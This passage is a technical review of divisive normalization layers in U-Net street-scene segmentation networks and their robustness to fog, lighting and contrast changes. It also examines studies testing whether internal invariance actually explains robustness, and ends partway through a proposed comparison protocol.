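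The division is also local, which matters in fog because distant surfaces lose more contrast than near ones. In the densest fog that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used, an edge on a wall 50 metres away keeps 37 percent of its contrast. If a unit responds only to differences in brightness, its response to that edge would drop from 0.8 to 0.29, but its normalized output (with β = 0.1) would drop only from 0.89 to 0.75. At 150 metres, the response would fall to 0.04 and the normalized output to 0.28.

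However, the layer amplifies every weak response, whatever its cause. If camera noise produces a response of 0.04 in an empty sky, that also becomes 0.28. And division can't restore an edge that fog has erased completely.

### The two networks

Both networks are U-Nets. In the modified version, each of the four encoder blocks begins with a normalization layer, the first of which acts directly on the red, green and blue pixel values. Each layer uses a 3 by 3 window and connects every channel to every other. The standard network has 2,749,902 trainable parameters and the modified one has 2,798,482, an increase of 1.8 percent. The difference of 48,580 exactly matches four such layers with 3, 16, 32 and 64 channels. Because the increase is so small, it is unlikely that the modified network did better simply because it was larger.

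The networks and the fog results come from the group's 2023 paper, which Hernández Cámara reprints in his thesis. The group trained the networks on 2,675 fog-free Cityscapes images, shrunk to 96 by 256 pixels, and used 300 more fog-free images to choose the best version of each network. They trained each design ten times from different random starting points and tested it on 500 other scenes. The 2025 study reused these networks and added tests on night scenes, synthetic scenes and controlled changes in light.

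### Gains by condition

The table gives the mean IoU over ten training runs.

| Test images | Standard | With normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes streets | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Light fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Medium fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Dense fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Real streets at night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Driving simulator (CARLA) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
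| Video game (GTA-V) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The fog results are the most reliable. In dense fog, the standard deviation across runs was 0.05 for the standard network and 0.03 for the modified one, so the 0.08 difference between their averages is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on clear images is also statistically significant, but only barely, since it is no larger than the standard deviation of either network. The night test has only 50 photographs, and 0.29 is still a very low score.

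An early version of the work shows why repeated runs matter. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo, 2022) reported a single value for each condition. The gain on clear images was 0.05, more than twice the later average. In dense fog, a network with only the first normalization layer scored 0.42 and the standard network 0.39, which suggested that one layer helps there. But over ten runs, the one-layer network averaged 0.38 and the standard network 0.40.

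In tests with controlled edits to luminance and contrast, normalization helped networks trained on real streets most when an image was both darker and lower in contrast than the original. Networks trained on the CARLA simulator gained most on bright images. They also performed best on images brighter and higher in contrast than real streets, so an ordinary street photograph is already dim compared with the images they handle best. The gain therefore seems to depend more on how the test images differ from the training images than on darkness itself. Under colored light, normalization helped at every hue and saturation except for a small group of very saturated blues that rarely occur in real life.

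Changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the network. When Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added foggy scenes to the training data in one experiment, the standard network's score in dense fog rose to 0.77, while normalization alone raised it only to 0.48. At night, the standard network with fog training scored 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the normalized network without it. Combining the two gave 0.78 in dense fog and 0.36 at night. Normalization is more useful for conditions nobody has anticipated, because it doesn't require examples of them.

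### Which of the four layers matter

The 2023 paper also tested networks with normalization in only some of the encoder blocks, again over ten runs each.

| Blocks with normalization | Mean IoU, clear | Mean IoU, dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The first layer contributes almost nothing to the gain in fog, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the network merely evens out the brightness of its input image.

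The formula suggests why the first layer doesn't help. Fog scatters daylight toward the camera, which raises both the pixel values and the sum the layer divides them by. For example, two neighboring pixels on a wall 50 metres away might have values of 0.16 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the layer divides each by 0.1 plus the average of the two, the outputs differ by 0.27. Dense fog changes the pixels to about 0.55 and 0.58, and the outputs then differ by only 0.04. The fog therefore reduces the difference to about a sixth of its original size with normalization, compared with 37 percent without it.

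Deeper in the network, many units respond to edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other. The added daylight cancels out, leaving only the loss of contrast, and division can compensate for much of that loss. When they designed the network, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had similarly reasoned that one normalization step at the input could correct colors, but that correcting the contrast of textures would require further steps after the network had formed filters for specific patterns.

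### Response curves and feature maps

To see what the layers had learned, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fed artificial 3 by 3 patches into each one. They varied the central value from zero to the maximum while holding its neighbors at zero, half or full strength, and recorded the output for the center.

In all four layers the curve rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the layer boosted weak responses relative to strong ones. More active neighbors lowered the whole curve. Both effects became stronger with depth because the learned ratio of β to γ was smaller in deeper layers.

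Any layer with this formula and positive weights produces curves of this general shape, so the strength of the effect is more informative. Training could have made β so large that the division had hardly any effect, but it made β small relative to γ, especially in the deepest layer. The network was trained only on clear images, so even ordinary daytime streets must vary enough in local contrast for normalization to be useful. The increase in the effect with depth fits the finding that the later layers matter most in fog.

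The 2023 paper examines fog more directly by showing two channels of the second normalization layer, one that responds to vertical edges and one to horizontal edges. In dense fog, the layer's input activations are close to zero in the middle of the scene, where the most distant objects are. After normalization, most of the missing edges are visible again. The modified network then detects parked cars that the standard network misses.

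These maps are the closest the work comes to measuring invariance inside the network, but they show only two channels for one scene. The researchers wrote that a quantitative analysis of such maps was still needed. They could have applied a layer score to the activations before and after each normalization step, but their 2025 study measured the final predictions instead.

Hernández Cámara also tested the normalized U-Net on ten well-known effects in human vision, using the activations at the end of the encoder. It reproduced one, partly reproduced four and failed on five, so using a biological formula did not make the whole network behave like a biological visual system. For example, people find a striped pattern harder to see against stripes with a similar orientation. The network had learned to reduce its responses in busy surroundings, but the background's orientation made almost no difference.

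### Prediction overlap

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested whether normalization increases invariance by giving each network an original image and a changed version, then computing the IoU between the two predictions. An IoU of 1 means the change had no effect on the prediction. Computing this IoU doesn't require labels.

| Change to the image | Standard | With normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
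| Light fog | 0.766 | 0.826 | 0.060 |
| Medium fog | 0.621 | 0.714 | 0.093 |
| Dense fog | 0.478 | 0.609 | 0.131 |
| Achromatic contrast × 0.6 | 0.649 | 0.786 | 0.137 |
| Achromatic contrast × 1.4 | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.039 |
| Luminance × 0.6 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.042 |
| Luminance × 1.4 | 0.848 | 0.886 | 0.038 |
| Chromatic contrast × 0.6 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.002 |
| Chromatic contrast × 1.4 | 0.848 | 0.887 | 0.039 |
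| Colored light, hue 0° | 0.464 | 0.800 | 0.336 |
| Colored light, hue 72° | 0.751 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| Colored light, hue 162° | 0.517 | 0.562 | 0.045 |
| Colored light, hue 252° | 0.657 | 0.772 | 0.115 |
| Colored light, hue 343° | 0.365 | 0.753 | 0.388 |

The normalized network has the higher overlap in all fourteen rows. Some differences are large, such as 0.13 in dense fog and 0.39 for light with a hue of 343°. The two largest gains are for hues of 343° and 0°, which are close together on the color circle, so they come from nearly the same light. When chromatic contrast drops to 0.6 of its original value, the networks are nearly equal.

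These values come without any measure of spread across training runs. In the 2023 paper, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05. If overlap varies as much, differences of about 0.04, such as those for luminance, are hard to judge. The fourteen rows also involve the same networks and often the same streets, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The overlap scores also lack a baseline computed from pairs of different images. Most street scenes have road at the bottom and sky or buildings at the top, so predictions for two unrelated streets already partly overlap. A network that predicted the same typical street layout for every image would have a perfect overlap of 1. The good scores on clear images rule out that extreme, but one network could still give more uniform predictions than the other. Computing each network's average overlap between predictions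 for different streets would show whether this affects the comparison.

### What overlap implies about accuracy

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute better performance to greater overlap. But the two are mathematically connected, so neither is fully independent evidence for the other.

The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance between two segmentations. In particular, it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Take the foggy prediction and the correct labels as the end points, and the clear prediction as the detour:

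1 − IoU(foggy, correct) ≤ (1 − overlap) + (1 − IoU(clear, correct)).

Rearranging gives a lower limit on performance in fog:

IoU(foggy, correct) ≥ overlap + IoU(clear, correct) − 1.

This holds for each category in each image, and also for averages if all three cover the same images and categories in the same way.

In dense fog, the lower limit on mean IoU is 0.609 + 0.77 − 1 = 0.38 for the normalized network and 0.478 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.23 for the standard one. The measured scores were 0.48 and 0.40. Given its overlap and clear score, the normalized network's mean IoU had to be at least 0.38 by definition, regardless of how the network works.

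The connection tightens as the scores rise. If the overlap and the clear score were both 0.95, the score in fog would be at least 0.90. For a very good network, high prediction overlap is therefore almost the same as robustness and explains very little about it.

At the values in this study, overlap constrains the score much less. The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit, 1 − |overlap − IoU(clear, correct)|. Together, the limits allow a score in dense fog of 0.38 to 0.84 for the normalized network and 0.23 to 0.73 for the standard one. Both ranges include the scores from 0.38 to 0.73, so greater overlap didn't guarantee that the normalized network would be more robust.

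Overlap can also be high when accuracy is low, for instance if a network labels every truck as a building in all weather. In dense fog, the normalized network probably repeated some of its clear-weather errors, since its prediction matched its own clear-weather prediction better (0.61) than it matched the correct labels (0.48). Overlap therefore provides some information that accuracy doesn't. Because it requires no labels, it is also useful for finding conditions that make a network's predictions unstable before anyone has labeled images of those conditions.

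The response curves and fog maps support the explanation best. They show that the layers behave as the formula predicts and strengthen faint edges in fog, and they don't depend on the final predictions. The ablation results are also consistent with the explanation. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reduced variation inside the network. Normalization could also help in other ways, such as making training easier or changing which filters the network learns. The 0.02 gain on clear images, where there is no fog to compensate for, suggests that it has some benefit of this kind.

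### What layer-by-layer measurement would add

The missing measurement is the normalized layer distance between activations for the same streets with and without fog, taken just before and just after each normalization layer. It would be fairly simple to make. If the explanation is right, the distance should drop across the second, third and fourth normalization layers but stay higher at the corresponding points in the standard network.

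The measurement should include the skip connections, because stability at the end of a U-Net's encoder isn't enough to explain a stable prediction.

The ablation experiment would allow a stricter check. It produced six designs with ten networks each, and the designs' average scores in dense fog range from 0.38 to 0.49. If invariance explains robustness, designs with a smaller layer distance should lose less performance in fog. The design with only the first normalization layer is especially useful because it contains the same operation but was no more robust than the standard network. If the explanation holds, its later layers should be no more invariant either.

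### Other biologically inspired layers

Researchers have borrowed several other operations from the visual system to make networks more robust. Only some of these operations could make responses invariant to contrast, and one can test this by halving every input to the layer.

| Layer | Operation | Output when contrast halves | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | Divides by nearby activity | Drops by less than half | Accuracy and prediction overlap |
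| Push-pull | Subtracts the response to the opposite pattern | Halves | Accuracy |
| Center-surround | Subtracts the surroundings from the center | Halves | Accuracy |
| Sparse contrast | Subtracts blurred copies of the image | Halves | Accuracy |
| Monogenic | Takes ratios of filter responses | Stays the same | Accuracy and similarity of feature maps |

*PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) replaces the first layer of an image classifier with push-pull units. Each unit has a learned "push" filter, w, and a "pull" filter, −w + w_max + w_min, which reverses the light and dark parts of w. The unit sets negative responses of both filters to zero, averages the pull response over a small area, and subtracts that average from the push response. In a noisy region without the pattern the push filter detects, the two responses are about equal and cancel.

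Push-pull therefore mainly suppresses noise. Subtracting a pull response of 0.1 from a push response of 0.8 gives an output of 0.7. If contrast halves, the output also halves, to 0.35. Bennabhaktula and colleagues measured robustness as the average classification error over 15 kinds of image damage, including fog and low contrast, at five strengths each. Their best ResNet50, which was also trained on altered images, had an error of 49.95 percent. They analyzed which spatial frequencies the filters pass, but not how much the activations change when an image changes. *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presented an earlier design that also targeted noise, in handwritten digits and small photographs.

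Center-surround layers imitate retinal cells that compare the light at one point with the light around it. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) reports that these layers improve recognition, particularly under difficult lighting. Subtracting the surroundings removes any brightness that the center and surroundings share, such as that added by a uniform haze, but does not restore the contrast lost to the haze.

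In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) applied a similar operation to images before they entered the network. They blurred each image repeatedly, subtracted the average of the blurred copies from the original, and optionally set the weakest values to zero. They trained five kinds of segmentation network on clear-weather Cityscapes images, with and without this preprocessing, and tested them on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

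They report better results at night, but results in fog depended on the network. For DeepLabv3+, the weakest of the five in fog, mean IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.51 with the best version of the preprocessing. SegFormer's score fell from 0.64 to 0.58. InternImage, a much larger network, scored 0.84 in real fog on ordinary images and 0.81 at best with preprocessing. Its average over all adverse conditions also fell, from 0.72 to 0.68. A fixed correction for contrast may therefore add little to a strong network and may discard information the network could have used. Nobody has shown whether the gain from divisive normalization would also shrink in stronger networks, because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested only small U-Nets.

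Two other studies did examine the network's internal responses. *A Trainable Monogenic ConvNet Layer Robust in Front of Large Contrast Changes* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) introduces a first layer with only four trainable parameters. The layer describes each point by two angles, one for the type of feature (a line or an edge) and one for its orientation. It computes these angles from ratios between filter responses, so the angles stay the same when all the responses halve. Classifiers with this layer were the most robust to three kinds of contrast change, including uneven haze. The paper also compares the layer's output feature maps under these changes, using a standard measure of visual similarity between images, although only in classifiers for digits, clothing, small photographs, and cats and dogs.

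*Bio-inspired learnable divisive normalization for ANNs* examined single units in a network whose divisive normalization layer combines division with excitation and inhibition between features. The units developed contrast-invariant tuning, which means that a unit's preference among patterns stays the same when contrast changes. Neurons in the visual cortex also behave this way. A unit can have this property even if its response weakens at low contrast, so a score that compares only activation strength could miss this invariance.

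## Testing whether invariance explains a robustness gain

Divisive normalization made a segmentation network more robust and its predictions more stable, but this doesn't show that the stability caused the robustness. Researchers have tested this link by comparing many existing networks, checking whether robustness carries over to categories whose images a network never saw altered, and training networks to be more invariant. Training for invariance is the strictest test, and it gives the least support to the idea that invariance explains robustness.

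### How far a representation can move before the prediction changes

In most classifiers the last step is linear. It gives each category i a score w_i · z + b_i, where z is the representation, w_i is a vector of weights and b_i is a constant. The classifier predicts the category with the highest score. The *margin* of category i over category j is the score of i minus the score of j.

If fog moves the representation by a vector δ, the margin changes by (w_i − w_j) · δ. The size of this change is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖, so the prediction can't flip from i to j while

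‖δ‖ < margin / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

With a margin of 2 and a norm of 4, any shift shorter than 0.5 leaves the predicted category unchanged. If there are several competing categories, each has its own limit, and the smallest one applies.

Invariance is therefore sufficient for robustness if the original prediction is correct and the shift stays below the limit. It isn't necessary, because even a much longer shift doesn't change the margin if it is perpendicular to w_i − w_j.

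Under the formula, a larger margin could also explain a robustness gain. Suppose fog moves the representation by 0.6 in two networks that both have a norm of 4. The first has a margin of 2, so its limit is 0.5 and its prediction may flip. The second has a margin of 3, so its limit is 0.75 and its prediction is safe. The second network is more robust without being more invariant. Accuracy on clear images wouldn't reveal the difference in margin, because it depends only on which score is highest, not by how much.

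The limit applies to each image separately, but most layer scores are averages over images. If every image moves by 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, no prediction can flip. If half the images don't move and the other half move by 0.8, the average is the same, but up to half the predictions can flip.

For a readout with several layers, such as a U-Net decoder, the maximum rate at which the score difference can change replaces ‖w_i − w_j‖. Known upper bounds on this rate assume the worst case, so the distance they guarantee is usually too short to be useful in practice.

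### Comparing 150 classifiers

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet classifiers using a score they call *effective invariance*. If a network predicts the same category for an image and its changed version, the score is

EI = √(p · p_t),

where p and p_t are the probabilities it gives that category before and after the change. If the predicted categories differ, the score is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for the same category give 0.6. A network's score is the average over all images, and computing it doesn't require labels.

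Deng and colleagues rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and, in a separate test, removed their color. They compared each network's invariance with its accuracy on eight test sets, which included ordinary photographs, sketches, artworks and blurred images. For rotation, the correlation was above 0.9 on most test sets. For removing color, it was above 0.84. Among 90 smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was above 0.9 for rotation and above 0.83 for removing color.

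These correlations are high, but they use accuracy on images that haven't been rotated or stripped of color. They show that networks with stable predictions tend to classify such images more accurately, not that invariance to a change protects a network against that change.

Part of the correlation also comes from including confidence in the score. A network that gives the same category a probability of 0.3 both times is exactly invariant, yet its EI is only 0.3. Deng and colleagues also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two full sets of probabilities and is 0 when they match. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three harder test sets, where EI's correlation was at least 0.91. They consider this a flaw of the divergence, because a network with low confidence gives flat, similar probabilities to every image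 and so seems invariant. The objection is fair, but the strong correlation on hard images still depends on how invariance is defined. Confidence alone didn't track accuracy well on those images either, so EI measures more than confidence.

The 150 networks differ in clean accuracy, size and training data, and each could raise both invariance and accuracy. Thirty-five networks were pretrained on much larger image collections, and another 15 also used large sets of unlabeled images. These networks tended to have higher invariance and accuracy. On the two hardest test sets, 83 networks had an accuracy below 20 percent. Most of the networks trained only on ImageNet formed a loose cloud on these two sets, and only those with additional data followed a line. Much of the correlation on these sets therefore reflects the difference between the two groups.

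Comparing versions of ResNet-50 keeps the architecture and size nearly constant. Fourteen versions trained with different kinds of altered images followed the general trend on ordinary photographs and artworks, but not on ImageNet-A. Three versions trained on more data followed it on all three sets. ImageNet-A is an awkward test for this comparison because its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

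Deng and colleagues also kept the network fixed and compared damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs. For each of six networks, accuracy and invariance correlated above 0.9 across these versions. The difficulty of the images can explain this result, though network size and training data can't. Heavy noise makes an object harder to recognize whether it is upright or rotated.

### Comparing the response to a deformation with the response to noise

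Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied small, smooth deformations, like those of a picture printed on a slightly stretched rubber sheet. Such a deformation changes many pixel values but not the correct label. They compared its effect on a network's output f with the effect of random noise:

R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

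Here τx is the deformed image, and η is noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount as the deformation does on average. The angle brackets stand for the median over many images and changes. An R of 1 means the network responds equally strongly to both, and an R near 0 means it responds much less to the deformation than to the noise.

Before training, R was close to 1 in every architecture tested. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern networks. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between R and test error was 0.97, and the error was roughly 0.2 · √R. An R of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an error of about 4 percent.

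The numerator alone, which measures plain invariance to deformation, did not correlate strongly with the error. A network can also reach a low R by responding more strongly to noise, which would hardly make it robust. The result therefore supports a link between accuracy and ignoring deformations in particular, rather than small changes in general.

The comparison has confounds similar to those of the 150 classifiers. Petrini and colleagues found that R fell as the training set grew, sometimes roughly in inverse proportion to its size. Pretraining an EfficientNet on ImageNet lowered both its R and its error. Architecture matters too. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that fully connected networks can be poor at learning this invariance, while convolutional networks are well suited to it.

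One could compute the same ratio for fog by dividing the change that fog causes in a layer by the change caused by noise that alters the pixels by the same amount. This would show whether divisive normalization makes a network less sensitive to fog in particular or to image changes in general.

### Transfer to categories never seen changed

Jang and colleagues kept the architecture and the images fixed and varied how many categories a network saw in changed form during training. They changed images from these categories half the time and left images from all other categories unchanged. If training on changed images makes the representation invariant, the network should also recognize changed images from the other categories.

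They trained an AlexNet on FaceScrub, photographs of 388 people with each person as a category, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They tested twelve changes to the face images. On ImageNet they tested only blur, high-pass filtering and the two kinds of noise, because some of the other changes already occur in its photographs. They made the blur and white noise strong enough that a network without special training almost always failed.

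| Type of change | Changes | Accuracy on changed images from the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Grayscale, hue rotated by 180° | High after training on only a few changed categories |
| Filtering | Blur, high-pass filter, horizontal filter, vertical filter, inverted contrast | Rose markedly with the number of changed categories |
| Noise | White noise, salt-and-pepper noise | As good as for filtering on ImageNet, lower on faces |
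| Geometry | Thinning to half the width, rotation by 90° or 180° | Low, especially for rotation |

Robustness to color changes transferred easily to the other categories, probably because the original photographs already varied in lighting. Even the networks trained without color changes were partly robust to them. For rotation, accuracy on the other categories rose by only a few percentage points.

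When the networks had seen only a few categories changed in training, their accuracy on changed images of those categories was close to 100 percent, but they failed on changed images of the other categories. If only three people appear blurred in training, blur itself is a strong clue to who is in the picture. The errors fit this explanation, because the networks mostly mistook blurred photographs of other people for one of the people they had seen blurred. To use this shortcut, a network must encode the blur instead of discarding it.

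Jang and colleagues then measured the invariance coefficient of units in the layer before the readout. For every type of change, networks with higher coefficients were more accurate on changed images from categories they hadn't seen changed. This relationship didn't hold for the categories they had seen changed. Where invariance didn't develop, some units responded mainly to changed images and others mainly to originals, with many in between. This specialization was clearest for rotation. An Inception network trained on the faces showed the same overall pattern.

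The experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made networks, and it shows that a network can be robust without being invariant. But it doesn't isolate invariance as the cause of transfer. Training on more changed categories also makes the shortcut less useful, because blur no longer narrows down the answer. The readout would then stop favoring a few people when an image is blurred, and accuracy on the others could rise even if the representation stayed the same. The coefficients also rose, so both effects may contribute.

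Specialization of this kind can't explain the gain from divisive normalization in fog, because those networks trained only on images of clear streets. The main rival explanations for that gain are wider margins and better filters.

Two related studies examined conditions missing from the training images. In one, Sakai and colleagues tested three methods of improving recognition under new orientations and lighting on four sets of images. Each method improved accuracy substantially, in some cases by more than 20 percent, and with each method, units in the middle layers tended to become both more selective and more invariant. Coincidence is less likely when three different methods have the same effect, but because selectivity and invariance rose together, either could explain the gain.

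*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) found a limit to such transfer. The networks were trained on some objects in all orientations and on others in only a few. Invariance learned from the first group extended to the second only for orientations that looked like a familiar view rotated within the image plane. Transfer depends on the particular change, so a network that handles buses in fog might still fail with buses at night.

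### Adding an invariance loss

A more direct test is to make a network more invariant and see whether it becomes more robust. This is usually done with an *invariance loss*, a term in the training objective that penalizes differences between the network's responses to an image and to a changed version of it.

In an early example, *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They shifted, rotated and scaled the training images and adjusted their contrast and brightness. In each layer, both the loss and the invariance score used a squared version of the normalized layer distance.

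With ordinary training, the network's layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels, even though the network had trained on altered images for 350 passes through the data. With the invariance loss, invariance increased with depth in every layer but the last. Accuracy hardly changed, at 92.2 percent with the loss and 91.5 percent without it. Hernández-García and colleagues call the new representations more robust, but they measured invariance in the sense used here. They didn't test whether accuracy fell less as the images changed.

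In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to recognize 3D objects from rendered pictures. They added a loss that penalized differences between its predictions for different views of the same object, and varied the strength of that loss. The last column of the table gives the share of objects whose prediction stayed the same under even the most disruptive change of view.

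| Weight of the loss | Test accuracy (%) | Prediction unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| 0.1 | 93.9 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 89.2 |
| 100 | 91.9 | 89.8 |

Invariance kept rising with the weight, while accuracy peaked at a weight of 1 and then fell back to where it started.

These numbers also put limits on robustness. A network is right about an object from every view only if its original prediction is correct and doesn't change. Without the loss, this is true of at most 62 percent of the objects. With a weight of 1, it is true of at least 94.7 + 86.9 − 100 = 81.6 percent, so robustness to the change of view rose by about 20 percentage points or more. At a weight of 100, the lower limit is 81.7 percent, so there is no clear sign of a further gain. But because the loss acts on the predictions themselves, invariance and robustness are linked here by arithmetic,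 as prediction overlap and IoU are. The gain is therefore little evidence of whether invariance in earlier layers helps.

The networks with the loss were also trained on views that were not used to train the network without it. When Zhu and colleagues added these views to the training images without using the loss, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, only 0.3 points below the best result with the loss. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from training on more views.

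### Training on varied contrast

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner changed only the training images. In 2019, they retrained five ImageNet classifiers for five passes through the data, setting the contrast of each image at random between 1 and 100 percent.

| Network | Accuracy at 5% contrast, before | After | Accuracy at full contrast, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
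| ResNet50 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| NASNetMobile | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose substantially at low contrast without falling at full contrast, so better general accuracy can't explain the gains. For ResNet50, most of the improvement came in the first pass.

The training also improved accuracy on some related image changes. When the researchers darkened or brightened images nonlinearly (gamma correction), accuracy rose by up to about 20 percent for one of these changes and fell by up to about 2 percent for the other. Under reddish, greenish or bluish light, InceptionV3 and ResNet50 improved significantly, but the other three networks didn't. None of the five clearly improved on blurred or noisy images.

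They also trained InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet201 from scratch under identical conditions. Training on images of varied contrast mattered most, followed by the choice of training algorithm. Networks with several convolutional layers before the first pooling step did only slightly better than those with one. In their 2018 comparison of eight ready-made networks, only the networks with several such layers had tolerated low contrast. The controlled experiment suggests that much of that difference came from training, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons of ready-made networks.

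The study uses "invariant" to describe the retrained networks' accuracy, which stayed nearly constant, not their internal representations. The researchers couldn't trace the gain in robustness to any unit or layer, so the study shows that training can produce robustness to contrast, but not that invariant representations are the reason.

### A controlled test with 3D point clouds

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, carried out the most thorough intervention described here. They worked with point clouds, which are sets of points in 3D space like those from a laser scanner, so they did not test changes in lighting. Their experimental design would work equally well for fog.

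They trained ten architectures with and without an invariance loss. The loss penalized the cosine distance between the representation of an object and its representation after each of three changes: rotation, random noise in the positions of the points, and occlusion, which hides part of the surface. They then tested all 20 networks on 15 types of damage from a separate benchmark. The table shows the average change in accuracy for some of them. The column "Same changes, no loss" is for networks trained on rotated, noisy and occluded objects as ordinary examples, without the penalty.

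| Damage | Similar to a training change? | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | With the invariance loss (points) | Same changes, no loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-scan gaps | Yes | 36.4 | +13.4 | +17.0 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 43.4 | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 88.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Rotation | Yes | 82.0 | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Added background points | No | 29.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
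| Impulse noise | No | 69.6 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Shear | No | 79.4 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The loss helped most where the damage resembled a training change and the original accuracy was low. With background points, the original accuracy was also low, but the damage resembled none of the training changes and accuracy didn't improve. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the gains transfer only narrowly. Impulse noise is a partial exception, with a gain of almost six percentage points.

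The networks that saw the same changes without the loss gained more on the two types of damage that improved most. Those gains therefore came from seeing changed objects, not from the loss's penalty on movement. The loss prevented side effects, such as the drop of more than five points for rotation and shear. Averaged over all 15 types of damage, accuracy was 72.1 percent with ordinary training, 72.1 percent with the changes alone and 74.0 percent with the loss. The 1.9-point difference is the best estimate of what the loss adds, but it comes from one training run per network.

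They also varied the weight of the loss in three architectures. In this table, "drift" is the representation's cosine similarity to the original under weak noise minus its similarity under strong noise, and accuracy is measured on objects with strong noise.

| Weight of the loss | PointNet++: drift | Accuracy (%) | PointNet: drift | Accuracy (%) | RIConv: drift | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
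| 0.1 | 0.250 | 48.3 | 0.057 | 84.7 | 0.085 | 77.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.140 | 43.0 | 0.036 | 79.7 | 0.045 | 79.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 53.0 | 0.019 | 77.3 | 0.053 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 41.7 | 0.020 | 79.7 | 0.047 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 28.0 | 0.011 | 81.7 | 0.029 | 73.7 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 reduced PointNet's drift by a factor of five, but its accuracy under noise ended slightly lower. Drift also fell in the other two architectures without a lasting gain in accuracy.

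Comparing different architectures gives the opposite impression. Among eight architectures with ordinary training, the rank correlation between drift and the loss of accuracy was 0.97 for noise and 0.98 for occlusion. Drift can evidently predict very well which network will fail, yet still be a poor target for training.

The results for different weights are limited evidence against the explanation. Each value comes from a single training run. There is also no network with a weight of zero, so the results show only the effect of additional invariance. Another problem is that drift isn't divided by the distance between different objects. At a weight of 2, PointNet++ recognized only 47 percent of undamaged objects, which suggests that the loss had pushed the representations of all objects closer together. Some of the reduction in drift may therefore be useless invariance caused by lower selectivity.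 Repeating the test with a normalized distance would settle this.

Building invariance into the architecture gave robustness, as theory predicts, but only to the factor the invariance was designed for. RIConv++, which uses only features that don't depend on orientation, stayed between 91 and 95 percent accuracy at every angle after training with the loss. With ordinary training, it was one of the two architectures most sensitive to noise.

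Part of the robustness gain also came from a better match between the representation and its readout. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the trained readout of PointMLP with a simple classifier built from the representations of undamaged objects. Under strong noise, this raised accuracy by 14 points without changing the representation, so the representation already contained useful information that the trained readout didn't use. After training with the invariance loss, the difference between the two readouts was only 3 points.

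### A protocol for comparing two networks

To test whether a design feature such as divisive normalization improves robustness *through* invariance, one can combine the best parts of these experiments:

1. **Keep the training equal.** Both networks should see the same images, without the factor under test. If one of them needs foggy images for an invariance loss, a control network should see the same images without the loss.
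2. **Match clean accuracy.** The normalized U-Net was already 0.02 ahead in mean IoU on clear streets. One can save both networks at intervals during training and compare versions with equal scores on clear images. Their margins also need measuring, since they can differ at equal accuracy.
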